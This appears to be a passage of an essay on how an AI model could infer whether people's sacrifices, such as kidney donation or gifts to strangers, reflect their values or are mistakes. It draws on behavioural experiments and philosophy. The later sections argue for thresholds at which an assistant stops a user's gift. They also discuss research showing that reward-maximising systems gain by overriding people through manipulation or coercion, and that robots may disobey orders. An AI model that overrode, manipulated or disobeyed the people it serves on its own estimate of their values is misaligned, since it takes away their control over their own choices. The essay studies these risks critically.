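Here N is the other person's place on the list, v is how much the participant would give up for them, V is the undiscounted amount, and k is how steeply generosity falls with distance. The fitted k was roughly 0.06 for controls and 0.016 for people who had given a kidney to a stranger. With V at 85, controls would give up about 12 for the hundredth person, and donors about 33. A model that applies the same altruism weight to every recipient can't represent this decline.

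Five of the six groups also scored higher than controls on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes not exploiting others for personal gain. But the medallists' choices about money did not differ significantly from the controls', perhaps because there were so few medallists.

All of this fits a lasting concern for strangers much better than a passing impulse, but researchers measured the donors after they had donated. People who have given away a kidney may come to see themselves as generous and answer accordingly. Kalenscher (2017) adds that the payoffs in Vekaria's study were hypothetical and that donors presumably knew why researchers were interested in them. Rhoads and colleagues reply that donors tend to describe themselves as nothing special, and that members of the public failed to predict which traits would distinguish donors from other people. That makes it less likely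 that donors were conforming to a stereotype.

Kidney donors, rescuers and aid workers scored lower than controls on the tendency to become distressed in emergencies, which is evidence against the idea that they help to relieve their own discomfort at someone else's suffering. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that a general tendency to feel concern for others predicted costly helping, while a tendency to feel personal distress did not.

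### Giving to escape the request

Unlike someone acting on impulse, a person under social pressure may see exactly what is happening and wish they were somewhere else. Dan, who gave only when his decision was unlikely to count, values the gift at 6 and the money at 10, so he keeps the money if he can do it privately. If saying no to someone's face causes him discomfort that he weighs at 5, keeping the money is worth only 5 to him, so he gives. A system that leaves out this discomfort will infer that his altruism weight is at least one third, when it is 0.2.

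With someone standing in front of him, giving was the better of Dan's two options. The system would be wrong to infer from his gift that he wants more opportunities to give.

The best test for social pressure is to let people avoid the request. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier did this with a door-to-door fundraiser near Chicago in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Some households found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, telling them when the fundraiser would come. People who enjoy giving could then arrange to be home, and people who dread refusing could arrange to be out.

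The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that saying no to a local charity cost people the equivalent of $3.80, and that their campaign left the people it approached worse off on average.

Most of the lost donations were under $10. Pressure therefore seems to explain small gifts at the door better than large ones, although a family's pressure can be far stronger than a fundraiser's. The British man whose sister told him to offer a kidney would have needed a way to refuse privately. Transplant teams can provide one by telling the family only that he isn't a suitable donor.

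Some people will even pay to get out of a situation where they are expected to share. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), gave people $10 to divide with someone else, then offered them $9 to leave so that the other person would never learn of the game. Eleven of 40 accepted. This is a strange choice for anyone who cares only about outcomes, because they could have kept the whole $10, or kept $9 and given $1 away. In a later version, where the other person would never hear about the game either way, only one of 24 paid to leave. Most of those who left the first version apparently wanted to avoid disappointing someone who expected a share.

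### Excuses not to know

People sometimes avoid a request by not finding out what it involves. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for someone else, or $5 each. Seventy-four percent chose the equal split.

Other participants saw only their own payoffs. The option that paid them $6 was equally likely to give the other person $1 or $5, and they could find out which, for free, by clicking a button. Forty-four percent chose without looking. Among those whose hidden payoffs matched those in the original game, only 38% chose the equal split.

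The experiment was small, but later work supports its result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies with more than 6,000 participants and found that 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant. Laziness may explain some of the avoidance, since looking takes an extra click.

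A system that observed only the original game would overestimate how many people want equal splits. Some people chose the equal split because they didn't want to be the kind of person who knowingly takes $6 and leaves someone else with $1, and an excuse would satisfy that wish as well as generosity does.

People who avoid a request to give may still value giving. For *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell ringers outside a supermarket at Christmas, sometimes at one main entrance and sometimes at both. When the ringers said "please give" instead of staying silent, donations rose sharply, but many more shoppers went out of their way to avoid them. Andreoni and colleagues think these shoppers stayed away because they knew a direct request would stir their empathy and make them give.

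On that reading, avoidance shows a conflict within the person but not which side should prevail. A shopper may avoid the bell ringer because the appeal is a nuisance, or because they accept that they ought to give and would rather not be reminded. In the second case, giving may express their values better than avoiding the appeal does.

Some people want to stop themselves from making excuses. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia ran experiments with more than 9,000 participants, many of whom acted as advisers recommending one of two products. Advisers can more easily persuade themselves that the product with the higher commission is also the better one if they learn about the commission before judging the products.

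About 30% of participants preferred the arrangement that made it harder to fool themselves, while over 40% preferred the one that made it easier, even when it cost them money. The arrangements changed behaviour mainly among people who had wanted them. Someone who asks for a constraint against selfishness has given good evidence that they value the moral choice. If they later act selfishly without that constraint, the selfish act is a better candidate for an error than the moral choice.

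### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife entirely devoted to serving her husband. She wears what he likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, nobody is forcing her, and she thinks serving her husband is a woman's proper role.

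Neither a cooling-off period nor a private way out would change what she does, because she has no wish to escape. Her choices also can't show whether she values her husband highly or herself too little. Suppose a model gives a person's own gains a weight w as well as giving other people's gains a weight λ:

| | Score for keeping 10 | Score for giving 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (w = 1, λ = 0.5) | 10 | 15 |
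| Self-neglecting (w = 0.2, λ = 0.1) | 2 | 3 |

Both people rank every offer the same way. The second person's scores are closer together, but a higher rationality parameter (β) would completely hide this.

The choices a person makes for others provide weak evidence of self-neglect. If a woman would refuse to let a friend give up 10 units for a stranger but gives up her own without hesitation, she treats her own loss as less serious than her friend's. She may have a good reason, though, because she has the right to give away her own money but not her friend's.

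Hill thinks the wife's attitude is wrong because she doesn't understand, or doesn't properly value, her own moral rights, not because of how much she gives up. A person can waive a right for the sake of someone they love, but only if they know they have it. Hill wouldn't call another wife servile if she moved to the same city knowing that her wishes count equally and choosing to set them aside this time.

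It helps to ask whether the person thinks they could have refused without wronging anyone. If they say no, asking about someone else in the same position can show whether that answer comes from a general rule. Suppose a woman thinks she had to move for her husband's better job. If she says that a husband in her place would be free to refuse, she is giving women's interests less weight than men's. If she thinks that either spouse should follow the other's better job, she may have a demanding view of marriage.

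### Preferences shaped by having few options

Hill's wife may have learned to want little because little was available. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this change of mind, which the fox doesn't notice, from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

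Asking people how they are may not reveal such adaptation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen didn't believe the widows were so much healthier. They had apparently stopped seeing poor health as something to complain about.

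If the sacrifice comes from adaptation, it should shrink when the person gets real alternatives. Suppose a mother always eats last and says she prefers it. If she starts eating with her family after seeing other households do so, she probably preferred eating last only because she hadn't thought eating together was possible. If food has also become cheaper, the test is less clear, because eating with the others now takes less from them.

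A mother who eats last may also be choosing the best of her bad options. Uma Narayan argues in *Minds of Their Own* (2002) that women who comply with restrictive customs often know what they dislike about them and what they gain by complying. The mother may be protecting her standing with in-laws she depends on. She would eat earlier if it were safe, but eating last is not a mistake in her circumstances, and an assistant that "corrected" her could get her into serious trouble.

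### When the label dismisses what someone values

An observer who dislikes a person's values can always say that upbringing or hardship produced them. Elizabeth Barnes raises this problem in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). When disabled people say they are content with their lives, others often reply that they have merely adapted. Someone who assumes from the start that disability must be bad will discount any testimony to the contrary in this way, so no testimony could correct the assumption.

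*Psychopathy to Altruism* classes people who donate a kidney anonymously as "zealous altruists" who take extreme measures and put themselves in harm's way unnecessarily. Whether the risk is unnecessary depends on how much the donor values the stranger's life, which is what the system is trying to infer. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* found no sign that such altruists neglect the people closest to them, based on those people's reports.

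Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more carefully in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Roughly, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, bad conditions produced it, and the person would probably change it under better ones. The last condition makes the label testable. But the first depends on a view of what is good for people, so a system that measures error against a person's own values can't use it to show that they made a mistake. The system can still treat harm as a reason to look more closely.

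The same scrutiny should apply to selfish choices. A banker who has never met anyone poor and keeps everything he earns also has preferences shaped by limited experience. If a system checks for distorted preferences only when people give something up, its conclusions will lean towards self-interest before it has looked at anyone's reasons.

In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Andrea Westlund proposes testing whether a deferential person is ready to answer for her deference when someone challenges it. The result doesn't depend on whether the observer approves of the deference. A wife who can only repeat that her husband knows best has not made the commitment her own in Westlund's sense. A nun who has given up property, marriage and career may have heard every objection and still be able to say why she thinks the life is worth it. The test can be unfair to people who are shy,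 unused to argument or questioned in front of their husbands, so the conversation has to be private and patient.

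## Ask whether the person stands by the act

Someone who defends their sacrifice after hearing the case against it gives better evidence of their values than the sacrifice alone does. This suggests that a sacrifice was a mistake if and only if the person would reject it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over without pressure.

Trusting the second verdict over the first is a normative assumption. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) defend it in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* by arguing that reconsidered choices are closer to the ones people would make if they deliberated fully and reasoned without error. They acknowledge that moving closer to those conditions might not always improve a choice. For example, a kidney donor who reads about the risks of surgery but not about life on dialysis might make a worse choice despite knowing more.

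### Letting people correct their own choices

Economists have mostly tested reconsideration on lotteries, where people often break rules that look hard to reject. One such rule is that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A over B when C is unavailable. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took 110 people, mostly students, through four steps:

1. Participants saw six rules as diagrams of coloured circles. For each, they decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could affect their pay.
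2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from studies in which people had broken the rules.
3. They saw every case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected.
4. They could change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule, to check that people weren't agreeing with whatever an experimenter showed them. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. They resolved the conflicts as follows:

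| | Changed the lottery choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit a rule they still want to follow. By that measure, nearly half of the rule violations were mistakes. People who had selected a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30% and 24%), so someone's principles are a poor guide to whether they will act on them.

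Later work makes the 47% look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People corrected violations significantly more often than they did for the reversed version for only two of the six rules. These were the rule about A, B and C, and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other four results don't show that people reject those rules. For one of them, participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts, but too few had selected its reverse to allow much comparison.

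Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about A, B and C on 451 people online. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. The effect is real but much smaller online. Many participants may not have followed the task, since at least 29% selected both the rule (selected by 78%) and its reverse (selected by 51%).

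In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Nielsen and Rehbeck. They left out the absurd reversed rules because they suspected that these had made the standard rules look better. They also used lotteries in which someone might sensibly break a rule, for example to avoid later regret. Participants reviewed all their choices about a rule together, including those that had followed it. Of the violations the researchers could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

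However, their classification makes intention easier to find than mistakes. Someone who never selected a rule, broke it and then clicked past the chance to revise counts as an intentional violator, while a mistake is recorded only if the person actively changes something, so a bored participant can end up in the same category as a committed one.

Prompting people to reconsider doesn't make them change their answers indiscriminately. Benjamin and colleagues asked students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them pairs of their own answers and asked whether it made sense for the two to match or to differ. Students revised 46.0% of the time when the answers were inconsistent, but only 1.9% of the time when they were consistent. Some students may still have revised because they guessed that the experimenter wanted matching answers.

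The share of choices that count as mistakes evidently depends on the rules, the lotteries and how researchers treat people who change nothing. We can't infer from these percentages how many gifts are mistakes, but we could find out by applying the same procedure to gifts.

### A version for gifts

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study attitudes towards fairness, but neither they nor the other three teams tested reconsideration on sacrifice. The closest study may be *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), by James Andreoni, Deniz Aydin and colleagues, in which people made choices about fairness to others under uncertainty. Most chose the option that was fair before the outcome was known, then switched once they knew more about it. The researchers looked at whether people planned for the switch and whether they wanted to prevent it, and concluded that most weren't being inconsistent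 by their own standards. But the participants were judging what was fair to others, not giving up something of their own.

A version for gifts might begin by asking someone which rules they would let an assistant apply for them, such as "don't give away money I need for the rent" or "give when a stranger gains at least twice what I lose". The person would then face real offers, including a choice between keeping 10 units and giving a stranger 30.

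Suppose a person selects the rule about rent and then gives away 10 units they need to pay it. The assistant shows them the rule and the gift side by side before the money leaves their account. If they take back the gift and keep the rule, the gift was probably a mistake. If they keep the gift and relax the rule, the rule was too simple, and the gift is better evidence of what they value. If they change neither, the assistant has learned only that the two conflict.

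The same procedure can expose a selfish mistake. Someone who selects the rule about strangers but keeps the 10 units might see the conflict and decide that they should have given.

Hardly anyone is ashamed of breaking a rule about lotteries, but people like to be seen as generous, so when the assistant asks about gifts, it should let them revise in private. It should also show them some gifts that conflict with none of their rules, since otherwise every question implies that they did something wrong. A second session a few weeks later, which Benjamin and colleagues included, would help separate a settled view from a mood.

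### Misunderstanding the options and failing to pick the best one

A person may reject a sacrifice on reflection for different reasons, and an assistant could prevent some of them more easily than others. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. In their notation, the best choice is the action x, from the available options X, that maximises

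u(F(· | x, I))

F gives the probability of each consequence, given the action and the person's information I, and u ranks those prospects by the person's own aims. The choice can go wrong in any of these ways:

- In a characterization failure, the person has the wrong idea of the options or their consequences, so they use the wrong X or the wrong F.
- In an optimization failure, they understand the options and consequences but don't pick the one that is best by their own criteria.
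- In a judgment failure, they use the wrong criteria, some other ranking v in place of u.

The condition about information separates error from bad luck. Suppose the engineer who reported a faked safety test missed a line on the form saying the regulator would name her, and would have stayed silent if she had read it. Her choice was then improvable. But if the regulator promised her anonymity and then leaked her name, a perfect adviser with the same information might still have told her to report.

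A sincere gift can still involve an optimization failure. Suppose a person gives a stranger's gain half the weight of their own, and has a third option of keeping 5 units while the stranger gets 25. Keeping everything scores 10, giving everything scores 15 and the third option scores 17.5. Someone who has read about all three options but thinks of generosity as all or nothing may give everything. They were right to give but gave too much by their own weighting, so an assistant should point out the third option and leave the decision to them.

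Judgment failure is the hardest to establish. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove it, because pointing out the consequences again can't refute someone who already knows them all. A transplant nurse who thinks a donor puts too much weight on strangers would have to find a fact the donor has wrong or an option the donor has overlooked. The same limit applies to Thomas Hill's deferential wife. Her belief that she isn't entitled to refuse may be false, but a comprehension quiz can't correct it.

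Comprehension tests are useful, but one missed a substantial share of the wrong choices when Bernheim and colleagues gave people tasks with an objectively best answer. Asking people how confident they were didn't solve this problem, since many reported low confidence only because they were unsure of the outcome. Similarly, a kidney donor who says "I'm not sure about this" may have no doubts about donating but worry that the recipient's body will reject the kidney.

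Another method is to look for the same behaviour in a similar task where it would clearly be an error. The experiments in which people paid into a shared pot with computers use this method. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments on risk, much of the similarity in behaviour between the two tasks disappeared among people who understood how the tasks differed. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments with computers too, since some players may have treated the computers as people.

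### Do kidney donors regret it?

Surveys of living kidney donors are the largest body of evidence on whether people stand by a serious sacrifice. In *Emotional and Financial Experiences of Kidney Donors over the Past 50 Years* (2015), Cheryl Jacobs, Cynthia Gross and colleagues surveyed 2,455 people who had donated at three American centres between 1963 and 2005. Ninety-five percent rated the experience good to excellent. Nine percent reported at least one bad outcome, such as regret or discomfort about the decision, a poor overall experience, financial burden or psychological difficulties. In *Anxiety, Depression, and Regret of Donation in Living Kidney Donors* (2018), Courtenay Holscher and colleagues found that 2.1% of 825 donors regretted donating.

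These figures make it hard to argue that most donors make a mistake. They are much weaker evidence about people who offer a kidney, because hospitals turn many of them away. Suppose 200 people volunteer and 40 would reject the decision on reflection. Doctors turn away 30 of the 40, along with 70 others for medical reasons. That leaves 100 donors, 10 of whom would reject the decision. If half of those 10 talk themselves into being glad, a survey will find that 5% of donors regret it, although 20% of the original offers were mistakes.

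Kidney donors have a strong motive to persuade themselves that they chose well, because they can't take the kidney back. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of two of their own prints to keep. Students who couldn't change their minds later liked their print more than students who could. Giving up a kidney matters much more than choosing a print, so a donor has far more reason to make peace with the choice.

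Regret can also mislead in the other direction. In the survey by Jacobs and colleagues, the only predictor of a bad outcome was failure of the recipient's new kidney, which raised the odds by 77%. A donor whose brother's body rejects the kidney may wish they had kept it, even if donating was the right decision on the evidence they had. Holscher and colleagues found that regret was more common among donors with anxiety or depression, but the regret could have contributed to those conditions or resulted partly from them.

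In a better survey, researchers would interview people before they donate, after the operation and again years later. In the later interviews, they would ask whether donors had expected what happened, and whether they would make the same decision knowing only what they knew beforehand. They would also follow volunteers who withdrew or were turned away by hospitals. If people knew what to expect and could withdraw at the last minute but still went ahead, their decision is better evidence than their later satisfaction.

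### How doctors already judge a sacrifice

Transplant teams ask prospective donors to reconsider before the operation, while they can still withdraw. The international body Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) set out the process in its 2017 guideline on living kidney donors. The team checks that the candidate can make the decision, understands the risks and is acting voluntarily. It obtains consent when the recipient, relatives and anyone else who might influence the answer are out of the room. In Britain, the Human Tissue Authority must also approve the donation, and an independent assessor interviews the donor on its behalf to look for signs of pressure or payment.

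Under the KDIGO guideline, each transplant programme should also set a limit on the risk it will accept. The programme declines candidates whose estimated risk of kidney failure is above the limit and leaves the choice to those below it. A surgeon may refuse to take part in a very dangerous donation without claiming that the donor has misunderstood anything or doesn't really want to give. An automated system that learned only from hospital decisions might miss this distinction and record every refusal as evidence of a donor's error.

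Hunger strikers pose a harder problem, because their capacity to reconsider may fail while the sacrifice is still going on. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, first adopted in 1991 and last revised in 2017, gives doctors a procedure:

1. Assess whether the person has the mental capacity to decide, and explain what fasting will do to them, given their medical history.
2. Talk to them in private, and look for coercion by the authorities, fellow prisoners or relatives.
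3. Find out each day whether they want to continue, and what they want done once they can no longer communicate.
4. If they lose capacity, respect instructions that they gave voluntarily while competent, unless the situation has changed radically since.
5. If there are no instructions, act in their best interests, taking into account their earlier wishes and their values as well as their health.

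The declaration rules out force-feeding altogether. Most hunger strikers don't want to die, but some will accept death to achieve their aim, and the declaration treats that as a decision a competent person can make.

If a doctor suspects that an unconscious hunger striker refused treatment only under pressure, the declaration allows the doctor to resuscitate them, even against their written instructions. If the striker regains their faculties and repeats that they want to fast, the doctor should respect that and not keep reviving them. The first resuscitation gives the striker a chance to correct a mistake, but once they have confirmed their decision, reviving them again would override it.

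Both procedures can distort the answer. A prison doctor who asks a hunger striker every morning whether they want to stop may wear them down, and a hospital that needs kidneys has a reason to treat a hesitant yes as a firm one. The person asking should stand to gain as little as possible from the answer.

### When the answer depends on the question

Suppose someone says yes to both "Would you give up 10 units so that a stranger gets 30?" and "Would you keep your 10 units, if the stranger then gets nothing?" The two questions describe the same choice. Many psychologists would call at least one of the answers an error.

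McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) disagree in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They point out that wording often carries information. A doctor who asks "Are you sure you still want to do this?" sounds more doubtful than one who asks "Shall we go ahead?", and a donor may reasonably take that doubt into account.

Alternatively, the person may have no complete ranking. They may value two things without having decided which comes first. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who was torn between fighting the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. Either choice would have been a sacrifice, and each description of the problem emphasizes a different duty.

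People often don't want to remove the inconsistency. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently depending on whether the label read "85% lean" or "15% fat". When participants saw the two descriptions together, only 15% changed their ratings. Those who had answered inconsistently were more likely than the others to think that was reasonable, and few people changed their minds after hearing arguments on both sides.

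An assistant should therefore show the person both versions of the question about the gift. If they settle on one answer, that answer is better evidence than either original answer. If they remain torn, the assistant can improve one option slightly, for example by raising the stranger's gain from 30 to 31. Someone who was exactly indifferent will now give, while someone who has never decided how to weigh the stranger against themselves will probably still be torn. Neither giving nor keeping is an error for the undecided person, because they have no ranking of the two options that either choice could violate.

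### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned to see this as theft from Jim's owner, and he feels deeply guilty. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he lies to protect him and then despises himself for being weak. If asked whether he did the right thing, Huck would say no. A system that treated his moral judgment as final would record the rescue as an error and might help Huck turn Jim in next time.

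In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has no principle to set against his conscience, only his feelings for Jim, and he acts on them. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has made him see Jim as a fellow human being, although he never consciously thinks of this as a reason. He is responding to what makes the act right, even though he believes the act is wrong.

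The test handles Huck's case better if it asks what he would do as well as what he thinks is right. Later in the novel he writes a letter that would reveal where Jim is, thinks about it for a long time and tears it up, saying "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He means this literally, so he believes he is making almost the largest sacrifice possible. He has reconsidered, and he stands by the act while still accepting the rule against it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, he would be among those who left the conflict unresolved.

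Huck's case shows why a designer shouldn't automatically resolve such a conflict in favour of the stated rule. Arpaly's reading suggests asking what the person has noticed that their rule ignores. Huck has noticed, to his surprise, that Jim misses his family as much as a white man would. But the designer shouldn't always side with sympathy either. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who had some sympathy for his victims and overrode it for a monstrous principle. Both felt a conflict between principle and feeling, and the form of that conflict doesn't show which side better expresses what a person values.

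George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. What observers considered good depended on their own moral values, and the pattern held whether a belief or a feeling had caused the behaviour. We should therefore be suspicious of how easily most modern readers conclude, without any doubt, that the boy who protects Jim is the real Huck.

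A slaveholder in Huck's town might therefore have said that his conscience was the real Huck and his affection for Jim a lapse. The people who label a preference-inference system's training data could show the same tendency. Labellers who admire kidney donation may label a confused donor's offer as an expression of deep values, while those who despise a religious order may attribute a nun's considered vow to pressure. A designer can test for this by giving labellers identical evidence about how someone decided and changing only the cause they made the sacrifice for. If the labels change with the cause, the labellers are partly reporting their own values.

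### A rescuer who dies

A woman swims out to save a drowning child and drowns. Nobody can ask her whether she stands by what she did. Other rescuers' testimony is a biased substitute, because only survivors can give interviews.

If a woman drowns while saving a child, her death doesn't show that she made a mistake. If she correctly judged that she had a 2% chance of drowning and thought the child's life worth that risk, she was unlucky. If she missed a sign warning of a current that made the chance 40%, we need to ask whether she would still have gone in had she known. The child's survival doesn't show that she chose correctly either, since she would have faced the same risk if the rescue had failed.

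When someone can't answer, the Declaration of Malta suggests looking first at what they said and valued earlier. She may have trained as a lifeguard, gone into dangerous water before or told a friend that she would never leave a child to drown. Frost, who confronted the attacker at London Bridge, had decided years earlier that strangers were worth taking a risk for, and his friends could have reported this if he had died. Such statements are weaker evidence than a decision made with the danger in view. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had endorsed a rule broke it as often as everyone else.

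Relatives may know her best, but they also have a motive to believe that she died as she would have wished, and strangers who admire the rescue will tend to agree. If nobody knows how she would have weighed a 40% risk, a system should record the answer as unknown.

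## Decide what to do while the answer is uncertain

A system can record a drowned rescuer's values as unknown. But an assistant handling a gift that someone is about to make has to choose between acting and waiting before it knows whether the gift reflects the giver's values.

### Help, intervene or ask

Let p be the probability that the act is an error. Someone is about to give up 10 units so that a stranger gets 30, and the assistant can help, intervene by stopping the gift, or ask first. Suppose that thwarting a real value costs 30, helping with a mistake costs 10, and asking costs 1 and settles the matter. The expected costs are then:

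- helping: 10p
- intervening: 30(1 − p)
- asking: 1

If the assistant can't ask, it should intervene only when 30(1 − p) is less than 10p, which happens when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.6 the gift is probably a mistake, but the assistant should still help, because the expected loss is 6 from helping and 12 from intervening.

If it can ask, it should do so whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.97. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5, and the person then refuses to give up the 10 units when nobody would benefit. That refusal divides the odds of mixed-up boxes against generosity by 7.5, so p falls to about 0.12, which is still just high enough to justify asking.

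Setting the threshold for intervention requires a normative assumption about how much worse it is to thwart someone than to let them make a mistake. A designer who thought the two equally bad would intervene whenever the probability of a mistake was above 0.5.

Asking rarely settles the matter completely. If one in five mistaken givers would confirm the gift anyway, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.125 and 0.91. If one in five sincere givers would also back down, perhaps because the question sounded like disapproval, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.88, so a badly worded question can be worse than not asking.

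### Urgency, permanence and other people

| Situation | If asking is impossible, intervene when p is above | If asking is possible, ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.75 | 0.10 and 0.97 |
| The offer is about to close, so asking costs 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.83 |
| The gift can't be undone, so helping with a mistake costs 60 | 0.33 | 0.02 and 0.97 |
| The intervention can be undone, so thwarting a value costs 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
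| The gift costs a third party 12 | 0.45 | 0.05 and 0.94 |

Urgency raises the penalty for asking a question without making mistakes more likely. Once that penalty exceeds 7.5, asking is never worthwhile, and the limit of 0.75 applies again.

Both helping and intervening can have irreversible effects. A surgeon can't put a donated kidney back, but a patient may die while an assistant delays the donation. If helping with a mistake does 60 units of harm and thwarting a real value does 300, the probability of error needed to justify intervening rises to 0.83. Delaying a bank transfer for a day is much easier to justify than cancelling it.

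Harm to a third party is different because it happens whether or not the giver is making a mistake. Suppose a father's gift would use money that his children need for food. If their loss is above 30, stopping the gift is better even at p = 0, and no answer from him would change that. The assistant should then record that it acted to protect the children, not that the father made an error. It also needs a strict standard for what counts as harm, because nearly every whistleblower's family loses income, and it would stop most whistleblowers if it counted all such losses in full.

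The assistant should not separately count the 30 that the stranger loses if it intervenes, because the giver's values already account for the stranger's gain. If the assistant counted that gain again, it could knowingly let someone lose money through a misread form because the stranger needed the money more.

### Why a system gains from overriding people

A system that simply maximises its estimate of a person's reward has no special penalty for thwarting them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that taking control can increase the reward such a system estimates.

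In this set-up, the system can either leave a person alone or override them, making them act with perfect rationality on whatever reward function it picks. Overriding can range from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. A person who is not fully rational gets less than the maximum reward if left alone, but gets the maximum if the system turns them into a perfect maximiser of their own reward function.

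Suppose someone values a stranger's gain half as much as their own, and by that weighting giving scores 15 and keeping scores 10. They give nine times in ten. Left alone, they average 14.5. Making them give every time would raise the average by 0.5.

If the system's reward function leaves out the stranger, it scores giving at 0 and keeping at 10, so the person's choices seem to average only 1. Forcing them to keep the money then appears to gain 9, although by their real values their average would fall from 14.5 to 10. Because of this omission, the apparent gain from control is 18 times what it would be under the correct reward function.

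The system could override even a fully rational person. Suppose the most they can achieve by their own values is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible. The system could make them want something trivially easy that scores 1, while they still score 0.599 by their old values. If the system assigns a 1% probability to this new want being what they really value, overriding them has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.599, or about 0.603, which is higher than 0.6. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability.

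Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts a person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. This definition has no natural zero, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as an override. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

A designer could add a reward for letting people decide for themselves. But a reward of 2 would prevent the override that gains 0.5 and not the one that seems to gain 9. Ruling out deception, threats and drugs altogether is safer than giving them a finite penalty.

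### When a robot should disobey

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as the darker side of an argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's model, a person gives a robot orders, and the robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, an ideal robot serves that person better than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

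As a person's orders become more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying them. The robot also takes longer to learn the person's preferences, because erratic orders are weaker evidence of them.

This assumes that the robot's list of possible values is complete. In simulations, a robot whose list was missing considerations was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant considerations was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

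The second result matters more for self-sacrifice. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order unless that order is best under at least one reward function it considers. If every reward function it considers gives positive weight to the owner's money and none to anything else, the robot will refuse to give the money away however often the owner asks.

They also describe a way to detect the problem:

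1. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation.
2. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone.
3. If it often wouldn't have, its list is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying.
4. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants.

This improved the results when the list of considerations was incomplete and did not worsen them when it was complete. An assistant could treat someone's first few small gifts as a trial period, but a kidney donation doesn't allow one.

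Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That is good advice when a designer may have left out the reason for a sacrifice. It is less useful when someone has mixed up two boxes, because their model assumes that people make only random mistakes.

### Systems that assume people play perfectly

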